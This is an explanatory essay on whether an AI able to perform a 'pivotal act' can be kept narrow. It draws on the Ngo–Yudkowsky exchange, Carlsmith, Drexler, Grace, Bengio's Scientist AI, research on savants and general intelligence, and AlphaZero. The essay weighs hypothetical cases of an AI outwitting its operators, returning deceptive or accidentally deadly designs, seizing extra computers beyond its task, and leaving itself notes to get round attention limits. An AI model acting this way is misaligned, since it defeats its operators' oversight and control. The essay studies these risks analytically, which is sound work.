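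Ngo also thinks agency comes in degrees. Good science takes some ability to affect the world on purpose, but much less than running a company does, and he thinks the training data might determine how much of that ability an AI gets. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than which underlying abilities an AI needs to have any agency at all. He argued that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been about as hard as making a million, because the science and equipment needed for the first one did not exist.

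Developing a vaccine is a good example of a skill that takes a lot of ability to do at all. Planning may be different, since a cat can plan how to catch a mouse but not how to fight a war. Yudkowsky himself described a safer halfway point, though he didn't say how to build it. The AI would reason about consequences in only one preprogrammed domain, using a separable part of its architecture, and would not have learned to reason about consequences in general.

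Ngo's more concrete example was an AI trained to do experiments that last a few hours or days. It would get very good at them, but over a month it would forget what it was doing, as GPT-3 did in long texts. On this view, pursuing a goal for a long time is a separate skill, which the AI never learned because its training didn't reward it.

Yudkowsky considers such limits on an AI's attention span a sensible precaution, but he doesn't trust them to hold. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL was trained to take in about 380 units of text at once and could then handle about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but it wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky. For an AI trained on eight-hour experiments, a tenfold increase would mean 80 hours and a hundredfold increase more than a month. Developers who relied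 on the AI's short attention span would need to measure how much it had increased and make sure the AI couldn't leave itself notes, because Yudkowsky pointed out that traces of past events can leak through the data it is working on.

Ngo also argued that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and much more for gaining power over other people. An AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but he added that anyone who doesn't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how much easier the scientific AI is to build, and how far developers can improve its science without also making it capable of taking over the world.

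Human brains evolved with little selection for doing science, a fact that both Yudkowsky and Ngo can use. People can do science anyway, which suggests that it draws on abilities that evolved for other things, as Yudkowsky says. But they find it very hard, which suggests that a machine built specially for science has a lot of room to do better, as Ngo says. Neither point shows how much general ability the machine would need.

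In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement when they compared narrow AIs with people of low intelligence. Ngo expected that before anyone builds AGI, AIs would be better at scientific research than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Such a person has the general intelligence that Yudkowsky says chimpanzees lack, and has almost the same kind of brain as Einstein. Ngo argued that it would be an odd coincidence if narrow AI overtook this person and then got stuck before it reached Einstein's level.

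Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck below both of them. He found it hard to picture something with the general intelligence of a chimpanzee becoming a superhuman scientist through specialised training. Ngo called this a strong prediction, but the two couldn't agree on a way to test it. A well-reviewed paper written by an AI would not convince Yudkowsky, who thinks many published papers only rearrange scientific-sounding sentences. A good result from a broadly capable AI would not settle it either, because the question is what a narrow one can do.

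### Which way ignorance should push the estimate

When Ngo asked what science and conquest have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. He argued instead that people who don't know how mathematicians think will imagine that proving theorems is more separate from other skills than it is. If they knew how mathematicians reuse the reasoning that humans developed for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other, he said, they would expect more of the skill to carry over to other tasks, so they should expect that now, before they learn the details.

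Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the parts of the brain that serve them, would be much too ready to assume that any thinking being can both see and hear.

Ignorance alone therefore doesn't favour either side. Somebody has to describe the mechanism, or at least say which of the two biases is larger for the skills in question. Yudkowsky said in the later conversation that he has specific ideas about how to build AGI, but that publishing a true theory would be a disservice to the world and arguing from a false one would be unsound. Withholding his ideas is reasonable for someone with his fears, but it means that other people can't check part of his case.

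Ngo also offered his own change of mind as a counterexample to the idea that learning more always moves people towards Yudkowsky's views. He had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AIs will shoot ahead as humans shot ahead of chimpanzees. After looking into the details, he decided that a sudden cultural shift had caused part of the human rise. He expects nothing so sudden with AI, because people will do whatever the AIs can't do yet. Yudkowsky replied that AI will have sudden thresholds of its own, even if nobody can say in advance what they are. He added that developers can run more and more of an AI, whereas nobody can enlarge a human brain or join several together.

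### The pit of generality

Tallinn summarised Yudkowsky's position as a "pit of generality". He pictures all possible thinking systems as points in a landscape with a pit in it. An AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to fall in and improve at a catastrophic rate. If this is right, making a very capable specialist a little better at its own job might be enough to push it in.

Tallinn and Yudkowsky refined the picture by adding a possible slide before the edge, where abilities grow quickly as developers add computing power. Yudkowsky thought this could last for months or even a couple of years. He was confident that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would fall in, but much less sure how far below that level the edge might be.

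The main evidence is again the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Tallinn described evolution as slightly tweaking some "banana classifiers", which soon led to rovers on Mars. He mostly accepted this argument but found parts of it puzzling. He asked why, if a small improvement can lead so quickly to much greater capability, humans went at least ten thousand generations without making that leap. Yudkowsky suggested that the benefits of extra intelligence may have run out before further progress became easy, or that humans are making the leap now by building AGI.

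Tallinn also noted that AI took decades to progress from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest in board games. Yudkowsky called this the best argument for a relatively slow transition, and recalled that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost a game to the champion Lee Sedol. A slow transition would give developers more time to stop while a specialist AI was still narrow, though they would have to know when it was about to become general.

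Soares, who moderated the exchange, wrote in the same notes that Ngo had asked why even the *least* capable AI that could make a difference would already plan well in every domain. It is fairly clear why an extremely advanced AI would, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires this of the least capable one too, and Soares thought Ngo had not heard an explicit reason to believe that.

Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from trying to think of concrete ways to save the world, and not just from his theory of planning. In Soares's view, Yudkowsky had found that all the ways that would work need a frightening AI, or something close to one. Soares imagined Ngo replying that Yudkowsky was assuming the decisive moment would come very soon, in a world with politics much like today's.

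## Is a capable system dangerous if it has no goals of its own?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that any AI able to stop every rival must also be good at planning in general, it doesn't follow that the AI would hurt anyone. A locksmith could burgle most of the houses in his street, but he usually has no wish to. Similarly, an AI might be able to outwit its operators but never do so, because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

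This hope differs from passive safety, because an AI without goals might still have all the ability needed to do great harm. Anyone who says that a pivotal act doesn't require general ability contradicts the inseparability claim, but someone can accept that claim completely and still think general ability is harmless without goals. Many of the best-known replies to Yudkowsky take this second position.

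### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated ability from goals in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which examines whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity. He concentrates on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
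- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could say what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

AlphaGo is an agentic planner by this definition, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner if it is only continuing a text. It would be one if it chose its words to achieve some outcome, even if it could only answer questions.

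Advanced capability requires only *some* powerful skill. An AI that was superhuman at nanoengineering but knew nothing about people would have advanced capability without strategic awareness. This is roughly the system that a weak pivotal act requires.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI might be highly capable without agentic planning or strategic awareness. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need either, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote, and the same may be true of most tasks that bring power. Specialized systems may also need less of both than general ones do. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, one might have expected self-driving cars to need a broad understanding of what is going on around them, but the cars of 2021 had little.

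He also gives reasons why they might occur together. Many valuable tasks involve achieving something in a complicated, unfamiliar environment, and planning with a good model of the world is a very general way to do that. Even if a task doesn't need such planning, the cheapest way to automate it may be to train one broad system and then adapt it. Training on large amounts of internet text, for instance, makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. Planning might also emerge in a system that developers trained only to predict text, and they might not be able to tell.

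Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of planning and awareness, and says he would be substantially comforted to learn that they weren't especially useful for the tasks people want done. His observation that the AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked one or the other no longer describes current systems, and neither does GPT-3's passivity.

### When the danger is in the plan

All this assumes that a system needs goals to be dangerous. Yudkowsky disagrees, and *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* explains his view more plainly than he did. It paraphrases a conversation between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

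Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nobody has chosen a plan, and no AI wants anything. Most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because those help with almost any difficult project. Specifying "acquire resources" takes very little information, while specifying everything people care about takes a great deal, so most of these plans harm something people value. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would probably return one of these harmful plans if its makers asked for a plan that works.

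Reading the plans and throwing out the bad ones may not be enough if harmless plans are rare. Wentworth thinks people who suggest this precaution imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding about half of them reasonable. If only one working plan in a thousand were harmless (an invented figure), someone who read a hundred working plans would have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one harmless plan, and would also need to recognise it.

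In his 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky made a similar point with a joke. He said he could easily write a program that safely prints a plan for saving the world if the plan was just to tell Ngo to save it. Finding a useful plan takes a powerful search, and in his view that search is dangerous no matter who carries out the plan.

In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess and proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is plainly wrong about chess. Ngo was willing to suppose that it is right about the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should resemble the galaxy more than chess. He found it suspicious that Yudkowsky draws the line at a level that most people can't reach but Einstein could.

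A chess program is harmless partly because it searches only through chess moves. Another commenter imagined an oracle that could recommend anything to win the game. It might tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, to hint that somebody knows about his affair. The oracle has the same objective as the chess program, and it arrives at blackmail only because it can consider conversation as well as chess and knows something about people. So a search without desires can return a harmful plan, but the likelihood depends on which actions it considers and what its model covers. The argument from the space of all plans is weak evidence about a search through a small part of that space.

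It is harder to say whether a search can become much stronger while staying that narrow. In a related discussion, one participant described a televised debate with a $1,000 prize. A debater might look for a better argument, hijack the broadcast to advertise a business, or ignore the debate to work on a vastly larger project. These options lie on a continuum, and some people expect a more capable AI to move along it towards the larger schemes. Others think an AI could improve mainly by finding better arguments faster. A critic objected that people already search for arguments this way and can't perform pivotal acts, so the AI would need a stronger search than theirs. That is true, but a stronger search need not consider more kinds of action.

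### Asking for a nanomachine

A laboratory might ask an AI to design a molecular machine that destroys GPUs and leaves everything else alone. The AI would hand over a design file, and people would decide whether to build the machine. Something could go wrong in the design itself or while the AI is still working on it.

If the AI has aims of its own, its design might be a trap that looks like a GPU-destroyer but does something else. Removing the AI's goals would remove its motive to deceive, but the design could be just as deadly by accident. Suppose the AI scored candidate designs by how many GPUs they destroyed in a simulation and returned the highest-scoring one, which copied itself fastest by taking carbon from whatever was nearby, including living things. The laboratory could add a penalty for harming living things, but it would have to think of every such penalty beforehand, or find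 the problem by inspecting a machine it wasn't able to design.

Even a very narrow nanoengineer could cause an accident of this kind, since it doesn't require any understanding of people.

The other failure happens before there is a design to inspect. If the problem needs new ideas, the AI has to manage its own work. It might decide to reread a paper, or set the main problem aside to learn more about boron chemistry. These steps are harmless, but they are plans in pursuit of a goal, even if the goal came from the laboratory's request and will disappear when the file is finished. Taking over more computers would also help the AI understand boron. If it can think of doing this and carry it out, the request gives it no reason to prefer rereading the paper.

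This failure depends on general dangerous capability, since the AI would have to know that other computers exist and get past the people guarding them. An AI that knew only chemistry probably couldn't do this, but a broadly capable one might, even if it had no goals beyond its assigned task. A system's lack of its own goals is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because even a short assigned task may be enough to cause this failure.

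### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of services, and he argues that people should stop picturing it as a single mind. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a design. Services can also do the work of developing new services, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually do almost anything people want, even though no part of it would have plans for the world.

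On this model, the laboratory would divide the work of designing a nanomachine among separate AI services. One would propose structures, another would predict how they behave, and a third would look for hazards, with people deciding what to do next. The third service would have no goal that depended on whether anyone built the machine. None of the services would need to manage the whole project, so each would have less reason to seek more computers.

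Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and shows how planning might reappear when systems are combined. He imagines a company that automates the work of its chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together these systems run the company, with both agentic planning and strategic awareness, even though none of them is trying to. People could perform some of the steps, which would provide a useful check, but Carlsmith suspects that firms will want to remove them as they become the slowest part of the process. Drexler disputes this. Carlsmith adds that interacting modules might also start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to.

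Drexler comes closer than the other critics here to denying that general ability is necessary, because in his model no single service needs it. But the services that together performed a pivotal act might have it as a group, in which case he would be denying only that the group is dangerous. To refute the inseparability claim with his model, somebody would have to divide a pivotal act into tasks so that neither the individual services nor the group could outwit the operators. That might be possible for a molecular machine if all the tasks are about chemistry, but it is hard to see how it could work for an act that involves defeating rival laboratories.

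### Grace on systems that do not maximise

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenges a different part of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that the fear of an AI seizing everything fits one kind of agent, the utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores highest on a fixed measure of how good the world is. Such an agent has a reason to control anything that might help raise that score. For example, an agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they would still fight over the energy needed to make them.

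No physical system is a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is too large to carry out. Grace describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows further along, and, far beyond that, a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She thinks there may be many useful systems that make an outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it.

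Her clearest example is a robot that runs on a very large number of reflexes of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not tend to become more like a maximiser, because none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself.

Some theorists expect an AI with inconsistent preferences to notice and correct the inconsistency until it resembles a maximiser. Grace replies that preferences can remain inconsistent after a correction. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it starts valuing oranges only as much as pears, its preferences are still circular. She accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency, but says nobody has measured how strong it is or how much would lead to disaster.

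She also doubts that buyers want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that makes Walmart more profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy. It never considers building nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers did not give it that pattern of behaviour.

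This is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI will try to take over, but the two examples have different implications for a pivotal act. Grace says nobody should expect the house-tidying robot to find new and strange routes to its goal, and Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act requires such routes. The Walmart AI makes strategic plans, which brings it closer to being useful but also means it has a good deal of general ability. Her argument explains why the Walmart AI might not use that ability against people, but leaves open whether an AI could do such work without that ability.

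### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for deliberately removing an AI's goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and, as a second precaution, severely limits the affordances.

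The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes the observed data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The inference machine is supposed to have no preference about what happens in the world. Suppose, for example, that the evidence supports a 70 per cent chance of rain. A standard training rule scores a forecaster who states probability q at ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The average score, 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), is highest when q is 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability the evidence supports. If developers gave rainy days double weight, the first term would become 1.4 ln q and the best answer would rise to about 82 per cent. Bengio and colleagues would count that extra weight as a preference.

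Under the ordinary rule, each question has one correct probability, so the AI has no freedom to choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. A forecast can still affect events, as when an election prediction changes how people vote. Scientist AI's designers would therefore have it answer as if it did not exist or could not influence the world. They admit that a real neural network will only approximate the correct probabilities, but they expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make a larger Scientist AI safer.

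They also say the AI could help design experiments without being an agent. In the earlier example of a jamming molecular hinge, the AI would estimate how likely each result is under each explanation, and a short separate program could work out which experiment is worth doing. Designing experiments is still planning, as Yudkowsky says, but here the separate program makes the choice, rather than the part that understands the world.

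It would be easy to add a program that makes Scientist AI dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could keep asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed the results back in. A user could also ask for help with a biological weapon. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm and block the answer if that probability is too high, together with security measures and laws. Their 2025 paper is a research plan. The short-term stage would adapt an existing AI model to act as a guardrail for other systems, and the long-term stage would train a new model from scratch.

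The Scientist AI proposal rests on the view that general ability is not dangerous by itself, and it requires a lot of that ability. The AI is meant to understand people and even to predict how deceptive agents behave. On the earlier scores, removing its goals does not lower D, its ability to defeat its operators *if it tried*, but limiting its affordances raises δ, the level of ability it would need to win. A laboratory might use such an AI to stop its rivals without losing control of it. Even then, Yudkowsky would be right that no passively safe system could have stopped them.

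To lower D itself, developers would have to restrict what the AI knows and can reason about. Bengio and colleagues suggest doing this by training a system on limited data for one task or by extracting a specialist from a more general model, but they warn that even a narrow system keeps some of the risks of agency.

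## What do savants and human experts show?

A few people have one remarkable ability and serious difficulty with most other things, which is roughly the profile that a weak pivotal act would require of an AI. Psychologists call it a dissociation when someone has one ability without another that usually comes with it. Much of Yudkowsky's evidence that abilities come together is about the human brain, so human exceptions are relevant to his argument. The type of ability also matters, because an AI could not stop a rival laboratory with a savant skill such as naming the weekday of any date.

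### Savant syndrome

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which a person with a serious mental disability has what the psychiatrist Darold Treffert called an "island of genius" (*The savant syndrome*, 2009). He wrote that as many as one in ten autistic people have such an ability to some degree. The syndrome also occurs with other developmental disabilities. According to Treffert (2014), it can be present from birth or develop later, after a brain injury or disease, and it affects males four to six times as often as females.

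*Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* gives a wider range of 10 to 30 per cent for the share of autistic people with exceptional abilities, and reports that about half of savants are autistic. The figures are imprecise because, as Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, reports of autistic talent vary with the criteria used to define it.

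Savant skills typically fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial work. Persuasion and strategy aren't among them. Savants also usually have an outstanding memory, though only for the subject they are good at. *The savant syndrome* links every savant skill to a massive memory.

The contrast between a savant's skill and their other abilities is not always extreme. Most savants are remarkable compared with their own general level, and only "prodigious" savants exceed the general population. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws extremely detailed cityscapes from memory. Pring notes that researchers now also apply the word "savant" to people with developmental disorders whose IQ may be in the normal range. Autistic people with special abilities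 even tend to have somewhat better social skills than those without. So a savant skill can exist alongside severe disability but doesn't seem to require it.

### Fourteen calendars

Calendar calculation is the ability to name the weekday of a date very quickly. The problem is smaller than it looks. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can start on any of seven weekdays and either is or isn't a leap year. Anyone who knows which calendar a year uses can read the weekday off it.

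The weekday of 31 July 1914 can be calculated from the fact that 1900 began on a Monday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so the next year starts one weekday later, or two after a leap year. The fourteen years from the start of 1900 to the start of 1914 included three leap days, which moved the starting weekday forward by 17 days, or two weeks and three days, to Thursday. 31 July is 211 days after 1 January, or thirty weeks and one day, so it was a Friday.

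Calendar patterns also provide shortcuts. The weekdays on which years start repeat every 28 years, except across most century years, and the whole calendar repeats every 400. According to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, savants seem to pick up such patterns through an obsessive interest in calendars. A few people without any disability also have the skill, including the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway.

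Savants may not calculate in the way just described. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* reports on FC, an autistic man who thinks of the days of the week as musical notes, from C for Monday to B for Sunday. He named the right weekday for nine out of ten past dates and nine out of ten future ones. Some savants can also work backwards, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as fast as they can name the weekday of a date. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* treats this as more than memorisation and describes it as "creative mastery" of the calendar's laws.

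That seems fair, since a memorised list of dates would be slow to search in reverse. But the calendar is a closed domain, meaning its rules are fixed and anyone can easily compute its outcomes. A savant can discover the rules and use them flexibly, but he never has to deal with a calendar that behaves in a new way. Calendar calculation is therefore a very clear dissociation but a poor model for a pivotal act.

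### A savant who learned languages

Language is a harder case, because there is no limit to what people can say in it. Christopher, an Englishman born in 1962, can read, write, speak, understand and translate more than twenty languages, with varying fluency. Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues report in *The Signs of a Savant* that he lives in sheltered accommodation because he can't look after himself. He can interpret between German and Spanish, but he can't play noughts and crosses, and he doesn't understand a child's game of pretending that a banana is a telephone.

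His test scores are just as uneven. At 27, he took a standard intelligence test, on which the average is 100, and scored 98 on the verbal part and 52 on the rest. On a vocabulary test with the same average, he scored 121 in English, 114 in German and 110 in French.

In *Linguistic modularity*, Smith and Tsimpli (1991) report asking him to translate passages from sixteen languages. He started at once and translated word by word, at about the speed of someone reading aloud, often without seeming to care whether the result made sense. In a Hindi story about a monkey and a crocodile, he chose "but" for a word that can mean either "but" or "crocodile". He translated a Swedish description of a cat purring on somebody's lap as a cat that "spins in her knee". When the researchers asked him to slow down and think about a whole passage, he became distressed and said he couldn't.

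Christopher's English suggests that his language ability has more general thought behind it than there appears to be. Smith and Tsimpli gave him 35 short dialogues in which he had to work out what somebody meant. For example, if Mary is offered coffee and replies that it would keep her awake, has she accepted? He got almost all of them right, and his only mistakes were on trick questions in which the researchers had swapped the names. So Christopher has a good deal of everyday reasoning, and he is far more general than AlphaFold.

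The most relevant tests measure how well Christopher understands other minds. In one, an observer watches someone hide a toy and leaves the room, and the experimenter then moves the toy. From about the age of four, most people realise that the observer will look in the first hiding place. Christopher failed several versions of this test. He passed versions of another, in which he saw that a container for sweets held a pencil and had to say what his friends would expect to find inside. An AI that could not tell what its operators believed would have trouble deceiving them. Christopher combines a great skill with only a partial form of that weakness, since he has some grasp of false beliefs.

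Smith and Tsimpli also tested the limits of Christopher's talent. They invented grammatical constructions that no human language could have, and predicted that he would be unable to learn them but that undergraduates would work them out by raw intelligence. The results mostly matched these predictions, although even the students failed on a construction that required them to count words.

This experiment supports Yudkowsky more than the rest of the case does. Christopher can learn new languages, so his skill isn't limited to what he already knows. But when the problem no longer resembled a human language, his talent didn't help, though general intelligence did. Yudkowsky expects a pivotal act to involve problems well outside what the AI has practised, where a specialist might get stuck in the same way.

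In *A review of Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli*, the psychologist Elizabeth Bates (1997) was not sure that Christopher, the subject of Smith and Tsimpli's book, is a true savant. She was also sceptical of their claim to have incontrovertible evidence that language is independent of the rest of thought. She grouped the book with three others that each argue from a single person. One person is enough to show that a skill can be separate from the rest of thought, but only if it really is separate in that person. Christopher's near-average verbal intelligence and good everyday inference leave room for doubt.

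### Why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others

Savants are exceptions to a strong pattern. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. He later explained this by a general factor, or *g*, a single stable trait that nobody can observe directly but affects every score. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) write in their *Guest Editors’ Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject that the basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century.

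If *g* is a real mechanism in the brain, and AI has something similar, then a developer who improved an AI's chemistry by improving that mechanism would also make it better at manipulating people. But the correlations don't prove that such a mechanism exists, because good health or good schooling could also raise many mental abilities at once. A correlation across people describes how they differ from each other, so it doesn't show which abilities one brain could do without. People with long arms tend to have long legs, for example, but a person can lose a leg and keep both arms.

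In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed that *g* could arise without any such mechanism. In their model, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes, the mind consists of many separate abilities that help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. The mathematics comes from models of animal populations. In a simple version, ability *i* stops growing when

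x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j,

where K_i is the level it would reach alone, x_j is the level of another ability, and M_ij is how much it gains from each point of that ability.

Suppose there are only two abilities, and each gains 0.2 points for every point of the other. Someone who would score 10 on each without this help scores 12.5 on both. If their unaided score on the first ability were 15 instead, they would score about 17.7 on the first and about 13.5 on the second, although their unaided score on the second would still be 10. If the two unaided scores varied equally across a population and were uncorrelated, the final scores would still have a correlation of about 0.38, even though nobody has any general ability.

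Two studies provide some direct evidence for this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. The standard *g* theory doesn't predict this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Both studies cover only two abilities, and a common cause could still explain part of the correlation.

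The model is mildly encouraging for building a specialist AI. The links needn't connect every ability to every other, and *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models* notes that some may run in only one direction. A developer might therefore be able to leave out the abilities that make an AI dangerous. However, an ability growing alone stops growing at a lower level, 10 rather than 12.5 in the example. More practice might make up the difference where practice is easy to get, as it is in chess, but Yudkowsky doubts that it could be for nanoengineering. AI test scores also correlate with each other, and again this needn't mean that a single mechanism is responsible.

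### Why great physicists don't seize power

Experts without a disability seem to offer a more useful comparison, since some of them do invent things. A great physicist understands nature far better than almost anyone else, yet she is usually no danger to the state. If an AI physicist would be equally harmless, Yudkowsky is wrong.

But there are several possible reasons why the physicist is harmless. She may lack the ability to win any political struggle. She may not want to rule anybody. She may be unwilling to give up twenty years of physics to build a political career. Or she may have no allies, and even a brilliant plotter can't take over a country alone.

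The physicist is an example of dissociation only if she is harmless because she lacks ability. If she is harmless because she doesn't want power, the comparison supports the hope that an AI without goals would be safe, but it doesn't support passive safety. The other two reasons are even less reassuring, because people could run many copies of an AI at once, which would have far more working time than one person and might cooperate with each other.

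It is hard to tell which reason applies, because someone who never tries to gain power leaves no record of how well they would have done. Angela Merkel was a research chemist before she entered politics and led Germany for sixteen years. Her case doesn't mean that most chemists could do the same, but nobody could have inferred from her years in the laboratory that she lacked political ability.

Human experts may also make scientific skill and dangerous capability look more closely connected than they need to be. Human brains, as Ngo argued, evolved more for power than for science, and physicists learn to bargain and lie long before they learn any physics. An AI that was equally good at physics might lack both that evolutionary background and that early practice.

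Even a perfect dissociation between skills in a human expert would not settle the question for AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a pivotal act takes somebody noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering. No human expert has reached that level, so studying human experts can't show which other abilities usually come with it.

### Was von Neumann a specialist?

Ngo argued that people differ greatly in their goals and styles of reasoning, and that none of them is close to an ideal planner, so the first AIs above human level might not be either. Yudkowsky replied that these irregularities already begin to fade as people approach Einstein's level. His example was John von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much an agent prefers each outcome. Yudkowsky considered him fairly reflective, not a specialist who put all his intelligence into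 mathematics and science and never formed an opinion about politics.

A reader of the exchange objected that von Neumann didn't live like someone weighing his preferences. At the end of his life he was terrified of dying, but he had overeaten for years and driven so recklessly that he supposedly wrecked a car about once a year. One answer to such objections, from another comment in the discussion, is that people don't have to be perfect planners. On this view, their plans work to the extent that they resemble good planning, just as someone who draws a fairly accurate map must be handling evidence fairly well.

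The reader's point about von Neumann's consistency is good, but it has little bearing on his breadth. A man can drive badly and still be very good at predicting what other people will do. Von Neumann would be an example of dissociation only if he had been poor at understanding people or politics, which the objection doesn't claim. He therefore counts slightly in favour of Yudkowsky's view. But he is only one man, and Yudkowsky picked him because he was broad, much as researchers picked Christopher because his abilities were so uneven. Von Neumann may also have had political opinions simply because he lived among other people, regardless of his mathematics.

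### From brains to trained networks

None of the savant skills described here involves open-ended invention of the kind Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs. Christopher came closest when he translated the Spanish verb *difuminar* as "difuminate", which isn't an English word but follows the usual pattern. He was applying a rule to a new case, which takes more than memory but far less invention than designing a new machine. The lack of savant inventors is only weak evidence that invention can't be separated from general ability, because savants are rare and many of them have disabilities that would prevent them from working in a laboratory.

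Savants are also a less useful precedent for narrow AI because even a savant with severe disabilities has a human brain and may keep much of its general ability, as Christopher does in English. Nobody knows how to produce a particular savant skill on purpose, so developers have no method to copy.

The correlations among human abilities are just as poor a guide to AI. Everyone who took the tests had a brain with roughly the same structure and grew up among other people. A developer can give a neural network a different structure, train it only on molecules, and let it practise for far longer than a human lifetime. If the developer instead trains it on much of what people have written, it will learn a great deal about people along with chemistry, and the human correlations become a better guide.

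## What do game engines and protein folders show?

AI developers have already built systems with more uneven abilities than any savant. Some programs that play board games or predict protein shapes are far better than people at that one task and useless at nearly everything else. They are the clearest evidence that superhuman skill doesn't always come with general ability, but each had a kind of help in learning that may not be available for a pivotal act.

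### How AlphaZero learned chess

For decades, the best chess programs relied on human knowledge of the game. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, scored each position with a formula people had built from features such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched tens of millions of positions a second for the best line of play. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaced this formula with a neural network that started with only the rules. They used the same method for Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

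The network takes a position as input and gives each legal move a probability, which estimates how promising the move is. It also predicts the final result as a number *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

These first guesses are often wrong, so AlphaZero checks them by searching. It follows many possible lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well in earlier lines, or that it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result from there, and AlphaZero uses that estimate to update its rating of every move that led there. It then chooses its move according to how often the search tried each option.

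To learn, the program plays against itself. At the end of a game, the rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π_a ln p_a

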